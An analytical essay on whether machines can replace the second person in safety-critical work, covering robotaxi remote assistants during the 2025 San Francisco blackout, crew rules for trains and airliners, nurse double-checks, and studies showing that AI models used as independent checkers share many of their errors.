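| 70 | 60 seconds | 18 minutes | 780 |

With 30-second requests, keeping waits short would take about 128 assistants, more than four times as many as on a normal day. Real cars often resolve a question before an assistant answers, so the delay in this example is too long for a car that can safely proceed on its own.

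On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a human assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

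According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. City officials also complained that Waymo was slow to answer them, in one case taking almost an hour. At a hearing in March, the company apologised but would not disclose its ratio of assistants to vehicles.

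More assistants might not have cleared every jam. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at the university, noted that some of the cars were blocking one another. An assistant who handles each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

Taking cars off the road may work better than hiring staff for a rare emergency. In the example, 70 assistants could keep up with about 530 of the city's cars if the other 470 or so parked somewhere safe. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will offer fewer rides, call in more assistants or transfer requests to another centre if necessary. This is a promising replacement constraint because it ties the number of cars to the number of people available to help them. Operators have to apply it early, since cars that are already stuck cannot park themselves.

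Growth will make this reserve more important. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target date for a fleet of 20,000. Random ups and downs in requests even out in a larger fleet, so a company needs proportionally fewer spare assistants on a normal day. At the request rate assumed above, 20,000 cars would keep 167 assistants busy and about 180 would be enough, a reserve of 8 percent compared with 20 percent for the smaller fleet. A company that staffed only for normal waits would therefore become less prepared for a blackout as it grew.

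### Rules for remote assistants and drone pilots

In spring 2026, California adopted rules for people who work remotely with autonomous vehicles. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the rules set training and qualification standards for remote assistants and for remote drivers, who can drive the vehicle. Assistants must have a driver's licence. The state had planned to require an individual permit for each assistant, but kept that requirement only for remote drivers.

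California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) gives two reasons for the change: assistants only give guidance while the vehicle drives, and they may change jobs so often that permits would burden the industry. The school-bus incident weakens the argument about guidance, and high turnover means more assistants are new to the job. But a permit would not have prevented the backlog in San Francisco, since a qualified assistant can still have too many cars to help.

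Other parts of the California rules deal with delays more directly. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. They must also report immobilised vehicles, and the state may restrict a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. A limit on response times is better than a fixed number of vehicles per assistant because it still works if software improvements mean cars need help less often. But regulators would need to check response times during emergencies, since a yearly average would hide very long delays on a single evening.

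There are no federal standards for remote assistants. Markey is campaigning for some (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, also thinks the blackout showed a need for regulation (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). The House trucking bill would extend the hours limits to people who monitor driverless trucks, but it is unclear whether the limits would cover assistants who only wait for requests.

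American rules for small drones started out much stricter. A person needs an FAA waiver to pilot more than one drone at a time, and somebody must normally keep the drone in sight and watch the surrounding airspace. In August 2025 the FAA proposed letting one person oversee several highly automated drones flying out of sight. The proposal would instead limit the fleets of some companies, for example to 100 active drones for package delivery under the simpler form of approval.

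Robotics researchers have a rough formula for fan-out, the number of machines one person can manage. If a drone can fly for nine minutes without attention and then needs one minute of attention, one person can manage 9/1 + 1 = 10 drones. The formula works only if the drones need attention at different times. A sudden storm could force all ten to land at once, much as the blackout caused many cars to need help at the same time.

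### Ships without a crew

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code covers cargo ships that run autonomously or under remote control, including some with crew aboard. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that it took effect on July 1, but countries do not have to apply it. The IMO planned to form a working group in December 2026 to organise a trial period, according to the Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032.

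IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes the goal as the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Every ship must still have a master with overall responsibility, but PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) notes that the master need not be on board. If the law allows one master to be responsible for several ships, a master ashore could face the same problems as a remote assistant, including long quiet periods and sudden demands from more than one ship.

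A voluntary code cannot change the collision regulations, so the duty to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing" remains. Cameras and microphones may satisfy it if a court accepts that someone monitoring them from shore, or software analysing them, is keeping a proper lookout. In fog or darkness, infrared cameras and radar could well do better than a tired sailor.

A crew's role in rescue is harder to replace, and even excellent collision detectors would not fill it. Autonomous ships must still comply with the treaty that obliges masters to help people in distress. A ship without a crew could detect a life raft, alert the coastguard and stay nearby, but nobody would be aboard to pull survivors out of the water. Another ship may soon arrive on a busy route, but in mid-ocean the nearest ship may be the only one that can help in time.

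## Why some tasks require two people

The law requires two people for some jobs that one person could do. One pilot can fly an airliner and one engineer can drive a freight train, but regulators usually require a second. What it would take to replace the second person depends on that person's role.

### Four functions of a second person

| Function | Human premise | What the second person needs |
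|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | People make mistakes without noticing | A separate look at the work |
| Taking over | People faint, fall asleep or die on the job | The skill and the controls to do the whole job alone |
| Sharing work in an emergency | One person has two hands and can think about one problem at a time | Enough skill to do part of the job at once |
| Refusing or reporting wrongdoing | People can be bribed, threatened or suicidal | The power to stop the act or to tell somebody |

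Two of these functions conflict. For either person to be able to take over from the other, each must be able to do the job alone, but then neither can block the other from doing it. A two-person rule therefore has to favour one function over the other.

The American military's rule against working alone on nuclear weapons makes it easier to block an action than to carry it out. Each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice promptly if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also needs a second crew in another centre. By design, if one officer collapses, the other cannot launch alone.

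The rule has worked less well against honest mistakes. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing they were unarmed. Several crews were each supposed to check the missiles but did not, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. The military also cannot assume that colleagues will report each other. In early 2014, the Air Force said that 92 missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating and not reported it.

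Banks use dual control for similar reasons. Two employees each hold half of the combination or keys to the vault, and one employee enters a large payment while another approves it. Many banks also make staff take two consecutive weeks off each year, because fraud that needs daily attention tends to be discovered when somebody else does the work.

Dual control fails when the two employees collude. In its 2022 survey of about 2,100 fraud cases, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators, found that more than half involved at least two culprits. Tips exposed 42 percent of the frauds, more than any other method, and most of those tips came from employees. These figures suggest that employees' willingness to report fraud matters at least as much as requiring a second signature, although the survey covers only discovered frauds and cannot show how many dual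 control prevented.

Approvers can also share a mistake. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send lenders about $8 million in interest on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, and accidentally sent them almost $900 million of its own money as well. The bank required one person to enter the payment, a second to check it and a third to approve it. All three misunderstood the same software screen. They believed that ticking one box would keep the principal inside the bank, but they needed to tick three.

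### Train crews

An American freight train usually carries an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who is responsible for the train as a whole. The conductor calls out signals and may notice if the engineer misses one. If the train breaks down, the conductor walks back along it, sometimes for more than a mile, to find the fault. If the train is blocking a road crossing that an ambulance needs, the conductor can uncouple cars to open a gap while the engineer stays at the controls.

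In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued a rule generally requiring two-person train crews. Railroads can apply to use one person if they submit a risk assessment, and some small railroads that already ran trains with one person may continue. Several railroads and their trade associations challenged the rule in court. Rinehart's August 2026 essay still lists the two-person crew among current legal requirements.

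There is little evidence for either side. When the FRA first proposed a crew-size rule in 2016, it acknowledged that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. Few American freight trains had ever run with one person, so there was little to compare.

Supporters of the rule rely on particular accidents. In July 2013 a lone engineer parked an oil train above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic with too few handbrakes set. The train ran away during the night, and the fire killed 47 people. A second person might have set more brakes or questioned the number, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that this would have prevented the accident. The case for having a second person to provide physical help is somewhat stronger. When an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, later that year, the FRA credited crew members with helping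 to move loaded tank cars away from the fire.

Railroads reply that one person drives most freight trains in several European countries, and that technology now does much of the conductor's checking. Since the end of 2020, a system called positive train control has covered the main lines where Congress required it. It stops a train automatically if the engineer is about to pass a red signal, go much too fast or enter a closed work zone. The system catches those errors even when nobody in the cab is awake, which can happen with a crew of two. In April 2011, a coal train ran into the back of a standing train near Red Oak, Iowa, because both crew members had fallen asleep.

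Positive train control therefore does much of the conductor's error-catching, and probably does it better. But it cannot repair an air hose or uncouple a car. A railroad could have mechanics drive to stranded trains to do that work, as some have proposed, and a sensible rule would then limit how long a mechanic can take to arrive. This might work well near a city but badly in a desert or a snowstorm.

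### Why airliners have two pilots

European rules require two pilots at the controls on commercial flights in all jets, and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to EASA, the European aviation regulator. Unlike missile officers, pilots can each do the job alone, so the rule makes it easier for one to take over from the other.

When one pilot is incapacitated, a second pilot has a good record of recovering the aircraft. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (single-pilot operations) (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from the 1980s. Pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. The 32 cases in charter and other on-demand flying led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The 51 recoveries are strong evidence that a second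 pilot helps, although the contrast probably exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because a lone pilot who felt ill and landed safely may never have entered the data.

A second person does not always catch the first one's errors. In 1994 the National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major American airline accidents in which the crew's actions had played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to notice or challenge another's mistake. The figure doesn't measure how often pilots catch errors, since errors that are caught rarely lead to accidents. But noticing a possible error is not always enough. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began to take off in fog while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. The flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear of the runway, and the captain said emphatically that it was. The planes collided, killing 583 people. Airlines have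 since trained junior crew members to speak up and captains to listen.

A recent American decision shows how hard it is to measure what a second pilot adds. For over forty years, the FAA let pilots with special training fly alone in certain Cessna Citation business jets that otherwise require two pilots. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), published in September, ended the practice. The agency had found incomplete and falsified training records, and had withdrawn or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of 14 providers in one category. It also calculated that these jets had about twice the accident rate of smaller Citations when both were flown by one pilot.

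Both groups of aircraft in that comparison had one pilot, so it cannot show that a second pilot halves the risk. The rate is also per aircraft, not per hour flown, so the larger jets may simply have flown more. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reported that operators' groups asked the agency to release its data. *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by October the agency's head was open to a new route to single-pilot flying, with extra training and changes to the aircraft.

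### One pilot flying while the other sleeps

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a smaller step for airliners, in which two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one could leave the controls and sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. Regulators call this *extended minimum-crew operations*, or eMCO. Long flights now carry one or two extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting, and the proposal could reduce the number of extra pilots needed.

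EASA commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to find out whether letting one pilot sleep during part of a flight could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls throughout. The researchers first described how two pilots deal with about two dozen situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, and then asked what would change in each if one pilot were asleep (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). They drew on literature reviews, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

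European guidance already allows a flight to have only one alert pilot for a short time. A tired pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The proposal would extend the time one pilot flies alone to as much as two and a half hours and make it a planned part of the flight.

**Incapacity.** Sudden medical collapse is very rare, at roughly 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours in one American study. Respondents to the pilot survey reported noticing a colleague in a subtly incapacitated state, which could include severe tiredness, about twice per 1,000 flight hours. Taken at face value, that is once in every 50 ten-hour flights, or about 44,000 times the rate of medical collapse. Pilots with something to report may have been more likely to answer, and the survey did not define "subtle". But the true rate could also be higher, because people notice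 only some cases.

A machine that monitors a pilot has to detect much more than a slumped body. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and a minute and a half on average, to realise that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues concluded that current sensors are slower and less accurate than a fellow pilot, who can notice sweating, a change of colour or an odd command, and then ask a question. Eye-trackers can measure drooping eyelids but may work poorly when the pilot wears sunglasses or the light changes. Software that looks for illogical commands has no commands to check during hours of quiet cruise.

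If cabin crew checked on a lone pilot every 15 minutes and the pilot became incapacitated at a random moment, the next check would be seven and a half minutes away on average. That is five times as long as a fellow pilot took to notice, and the crew member might still miss subtle cases. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of solo flying by tired pilots. Five crews entered an Airbus A320 simulator after a 3 a.m. arrival, and each captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the next seat. Captains felt more tired and more bored while alone than before or after, and some believed they had briefly nodded off. Letting one pilot rest may therefore tire the other while no one else in the cockpit is awake to notice.

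People think poorly just after waking, a state called *sleep inertia* that can last up to 35 minutes. In three of the five crews, the researchers woke the first officer early with news that the destination airport had closed, then started an engine fire three minutes later. The other two crews faced the same fire about 40 minutes after a full rest period. Both groups completed the emergency steps equally fast, but one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to help, so his captain handled the fire alone. With so few crews, the equal times are weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless.

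Some emergencies leave only seconds to respond. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act sensibly. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask within that time. If the pilot flying were too slow as well, both could lose consciousness.

**Lost cross-checks.** *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment, which tested decision-making. Nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator. In one, a passenger became gradually sicker, and in the other, the aircraft lost two hydraulic systems. The captain waited outside the cockpit and, to imitate sleep inertia, was supposed to take no part in decisions for 15 minutes after being called back.

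In 8 of the 18 runs, the pilot flying chose a diversion airport and turned towards it before the captain was back on duty. In four of those runs, the crew later changed the airport. One pilot picked Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed it. His captain also asked for directions to Lisbon at first, and they found the mistake only when they went through the options together. In this case, a second pilot who simply accepted the plan would have repeated the error.

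The experiment had no comparison group of crews who stayed together, so nobody can tell how many of the four choices two pilots would have got right straight away. Changing a plan also doesn't prove that the original plan was dangerous. In another run, the pilot flying accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure, and an automatic warning alerted them to the error without any help from a second pilot.

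Captains found it very hard to sit and watch. Five of the nine broke the 15-minute waiting rule in the sick-passenger scenario, and six broke it in the hydraulic failure. A real airline could expect the same, so a fixed waiting time is a poor safeguard. First officers, by contrast, said that in real life they might hesitate to wake a captain for something that turned out to be minor.

Healthy pilots use the toilet every two hours or slightly longer on average, but the plan had one pilot flying alone for two and a half hours. A pilot who cannot wait has to leave the aircraft to someone who has just woken up.

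### What the study concluded

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an *equivalent level of safety*, meaning that cruising with one pilot is at least as safe as the arrangement it would replace. This is a weaker finding than saying one-pilot cruising is dangerous. Manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems they planned to add, so the researchers often could not judge whether a proposed solution would work. But the burden of proof lies with those who want to remove the pilot, and safeguards they haven't described provide little evidence of safety.

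To replace the second pilot during the cruise, a new cockpit would have to do at least the following:

- Detect partial as well as total incapacity, about as fast as a colleague would, without attaching intrusive sensors to the pilot.
- Keep the aircraft safe from the moment of incapacity until the other pilot can take control.
- Check the pilot's decisions as well as a second pilot would. Software can already check some predictable tasks, but not all of them.
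- Work out what a technical failure means for landing, so that a busy pilot need not enter the figures by hand.
- Show a pilot who has just woken what has happened during the rest.

EASA now wants manufacturers to develop such a "smart cockpit" for ordinary two-pilot flights first. Only data from those flights could support a move to a smaller crew. This order is sensible because if the monitoring system misses an ill pilot during the trial, the other pilot can still fly the aircraft. The trial would also show whether the equipment raises so many false alarms that crews start to ignore it.

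EASA has moved its target for a decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is meanwhile working towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, including in the cockpit. ALPA, the largest American pilots' union, warns in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure for smaller crews has not gone away.

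Pilots' unions have jobs to protect, but there is some support for their suspicion that the motive is commercial. In FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*, Juan-Carlos Lozano of the European Cockpit Association calls the proposal "commercially driven". Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts. With longer shifts, a flight might depend on both pilots getting their planned rest. Waking a colleague early could then mean landing somewhere else, so a lone pilot would have a strong reason not to ask for help. Truck drivers face much the same pressure when a delivery is late.

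Removing the second pilot for the whole flight would be harder still. If the only pilot became incapacitated near the ground, there would be only seconds to react, so the aircraft would have to be able to fly and land itself. Some small aircraft already have an automatic landing system that a passenger can start with a button. A pilot on the ground could help instead, but Rutten and colleagues point out that this depends on a secure radio link and on a person who, like the remote assistants of driverless cars, may be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded.

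### Germanwings and the second person in the cockpit

On March 24, 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps. All 150 people aboard died. The captain spent the last minutes trying to break through the cockpit door, which airlines had reinforced after the September 11, 2001 attacks to keep hijackers out.

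Three days later, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times. If one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would wait in the cockpit until the pilot returned, as was already normal in the United States. A flight attendant cannot take over from a pilot or check much of the flying, so the measure relied almost entirely on the attendant refusing to go along with an attempt to crash the plane. The attendant could open the door, call for help, or perhaps deter the pilot by being there.

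In 2016 EASA relaxed the recommendation and let each airline decide based on its own risk assessment. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the requirement in 2017. They argued that it had not made flying safer and had added risks, because the cockpit door opened more often and for longer, and more people had access to the controls.

Their argument is plausible, but these events are too rare for any airline to prove it with statistics. A second person doesn't guarantee safety. American investigators concluded that a relief co-pilot deliberately put EgyptAir Flight 990 into a dive in 1999 while alone in the cockpit, a finding that Egypt disputes. The captain came back and tried to pull up, but all 217 people aboard died. An extra person can also be the danger. In October 2023, an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit of a Horizon Air flight tried to shut down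 both engines, and the two pilots on duty stopped him.

In 2012, a JetBlue co-pilot persuaded a captain who was behaving irrationally to leave the cockpit, locked the door and landed safely with the help of an off-duty pilot. The locked door and the co-pilot's ability to fly the aircraft alone protected this flight, but the same two conditions allowed Lubitz to crash the Germanwings flight.

The best chance to stop Lubitz had come earlier. French investigators found that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. Nobody told the airline or the aviation authority, partly because German rules on medical confidentiality were unclear about when a doctor should report a patient. European rules now require pilots to have a psychological assessment before they start flying for an airline, and access to a peer-support programme where they can seek help without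 automatically losing their careers. These measures shift the job of reporting a problem from the cockpit to people who have more time to notice one.

### When nurses check each other

Hospitals provide better evidence on whether a second person catches errors, because researchers can watch thousands of checks. Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines and medicines for children. For the check to be independent, the second nurse has to read the prescription and calculate the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer.

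Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, followed 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Reviewers who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's records. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
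|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| "Primed": the first nurse shared information that could influence the second | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses almost always followed the double-checking rule, but among the doses it covered, those that were double-checked were not significantly less likely to contain an error. The study mostly tested the usual practice, in which one nurse says "five millilitres" and the other agrees. It included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per thousand doses.

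An earlier observational study supports the same conclusion. Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy (2014) watched nurses give 2,000 doses in a British children's hospital and found that the second nurse calculated the dose independently only 30 percent of the time.

The Australian researchers did find that the odds of an error were 29 percent lower when nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, so the colleague looks harder. Or the nurses who asked may have been more careful to begin with.

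A second check can work when people do it properly. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of American nurses to single or double checks in a simulated emergency, with errors planted in the medicines. Nurses caught a wrong dose 9 percent of the time with a single check and 33 percent with a double check, and a wrong vial 54 and 100 percent of the time. The sample was small, and the nurses may have tried harder than on an ordinary shift because they knew researchers were watching, yet double checks still missed two-thirds of the wrong doses.

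A hospital that wants a second nurse to catch errors would do better to require independent checks for a few dangerous medicines than nominal checks for hundreds. For example, the second nurse could calculate the dose and enter it into a computer before seeing the first nurse's figure.

### What a machine can already do

Machines are already good at catching errors that people can define in advance. Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010) observed 14,041 doses in an American hospital that was introducing barcode scanners. Nurses scanned the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the computer compared both with the prescription. Errors other than bad timing fell from 11.5 to 6.8 percent of doses. A colleague's answer can't influence a scanner, as it can a primed nurse. But if the doctor has prescribed the wrong medicine, the scan will still match. A second AI might catch more of these mistakes,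 if it doesn't make the same ones as the first.

Machines can partly take over from an operator who becomes unfit to continue. They can descend, navigate and land an aircraft, and can stop a train. They still have trouble detecting when a person who is sitting upright with open eyes has become unfit. If software does the whole job with nobody at the controls, this detection problem goes away, but the designers need a backup for the software.

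In an emergency, software can run checklists, calculate landing distances and monitor the instruments while a person deals with the cause. It does less well when the work is physical or the situation is new. A company that removes a conductor or a pilot has to show who will do that work and how soon they can start.

Refusal is the second person's hardest function to replace, although a machine can block an act that its designers anticipated, such as a payment above a limit or the arming of a nuclear weapon without a code. The Germanwings autopilot accepted a target altitude of 100 feet over the Alps, but designers could build one that rejects such a setting. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have had a system that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground.

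But a machine that can overrule people can also overrule them when they are right. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Automatic refusal is safest where stopping does little harm, as with a bank payment that can wait until morning. In flight, a pilot may need to override the machine, but any override available to that pilot is also available to a suicidal one.

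A machine blocks only what its rules cover, and whoever controls the software can change those rules. A bank clerk can refuse a payment because the customer sounds frightened, or tell an auditor that the manager keeps asking for exceptions. To do this, the clerk has to understand what is happening, have the power to stop it, and be able to refuse without losing the job. Requiring a second signature gives no protection if the manager can approve the payment alone after the clerk says no, or can easily find a more obliging clerk.

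## Whether a second AI can replace the second person

A bank could let one AI prepare each payment and a second AI approve it. The second would look at every payment, however many there were, and couldn't lose its job for refusing one. But it would protect the bank only if the two AIs rarely made the same mistake, and if the second refused when the first did something it shouldn't.

### The chance that both checkers err

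Suppose each of two checkers gets a case wrong with probability p. If their errors have nothing to do with each other, both are wrong with probability p². Two checkers who each err once in 100 cases will then err together once in 10,000. If their errors are correlated, the chance that both err is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

where r is the correlation, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for checkers who always err together. To see why, score each checker 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The average product of the two scores is the chance that both err. It equals the product of the two averages, p², plus the covariance, which here is r times p(1 − p).

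With p = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Correlation r | Cases in 10,000 where both err | Share of the first checker's errors that the second also makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 11% |
| 0.39 | 40 | 40% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the number of shared errors. At 0.39, the second checker is still useful because it catches 60 percent of the first's errors, but a company that assumed independence would expect it to catch 99 percent.

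The 0.39 figure comes from an experiment on a language task in which AIs were wrong about a third of the time. It is only an illustration here, because the errors of two AIs checking payments or drug doses could overlap much more or much less.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran that experiment with nine AI models from seven families (groups of related models, usually from one developer). Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

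The *effective number of independent checks* is how many truly independent checkers would carry as much information as a group whose errors overlap. For k checkers with an average correlation of φ between their errors, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation, φ, was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because the total can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes.

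The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors overlap slightly more.

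Kohli repeated the test on two similar sets of questions and got between 2.2 and 2.5 votes across the three. The corresponding human figures were between 4.0 and 5.8, which seems to suggest that people are about twice as independent, although Kohli did not assemble any panels of people. The human figures come from drawing ten labels at random from the hundred or so that each question had received and treating them as ten people's answers.

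This method favours people in two ways. The draws for each question were separate, so the simulated people could share errors only when a question was hard for everyone, whereas two real nurses who trained on the same ward may also share habits. The answer key was the most common human answer, so people as a group could never be marked wrong, while all nine models disagreed with the key on 51 questions. The low figure for the AIs is convincing, but the comparison with people is not good evidence that a second person is worth twice as much as a second AI.

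### Whether a different developer helps

An obvious remedy is to buy the second AI from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with more than 350 models in all. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choice. People would probably exceed 33 percent too, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

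Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade the others' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A second AI at the bank could approve a bad payment for the same reason.

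Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors were less correlated among three versions of Google's Gemini, at 0.42.

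What did reduce the overlap was combining strong judges with much weaker ones. The correlation between a leading model and a small, freely downloadable one averaged only 0.07. The weak judges were right just 66 percent of the time, so it is not obvious that adding one is a good trade. For two checkers with different error rates p and q, the chance that both err is pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). With Hossain and colleagues' averages, this gives:

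| Pair of judges | Both wrong, per 1,000 cases | Judges disagree, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 48 | 65 |
| One leading model and one weak model | 36 | 348 |

The weak model lets fewer shared errors through, but a reviewer has to settle more than five times as many disagreements. This might be worthwhile for a few very large payments a day. With thousands of small ones, the reviewer would soon start approving them out of habit.

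### Programs that share a fault

Software engineers faced this problem long before there were AI judges. Some hoped to make programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the finished versions vote on each answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of whether such programs fail independently.

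Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program passed 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with 127 expected if they had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On some inputs, eight failed. The students were told not to discuss the work, but they named similar parts as the hardest.

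Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Twenty-seven of these programs never failed in the million-input test, a much better record than the students'. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected.

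Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the AI-written programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, while the smallest circle containing them is only about as wide as the distance between the outer two. Programs by different models, in different languages, made this mistake and failed on exactly the same inputs.

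Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and failures averaged 131 for a group, compared with 387 for a single program. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with AI agents is useful.

The average hides the fact that voting helped much more with one program's own failures than with a mistake that many programs shared. One bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures of the 48 programs, but two good programs can easily outvote it. The published figures fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. About 31.3 percent of all groups of three contain at least two of those 18, so the average group would fail about 131 times. Nearly all the failures that remained after voting therefore came from the shared mistake.

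A two-person rule doesn't usually work by majority vote. Both people must agree, and either can stop the action. Under the same assumption about the 18 programs, this makes a large difference:

| Programs chosen at random from the 48 | Chance that the shared mistake gets through |
|---|---|
| One program | 38% |
| Three, with a majority vote | 31% |
| Two that must agree | 14% |
| Three that must all agree | 5% |

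The drawback is that the system stops whenever the programs disagree, so it needs a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed, which delayed trains but kept passengers safe. The Airbus A310's flap controls also disconnected when two programs disagreed, which was acceptable because the pilots had backup procedures for landing.

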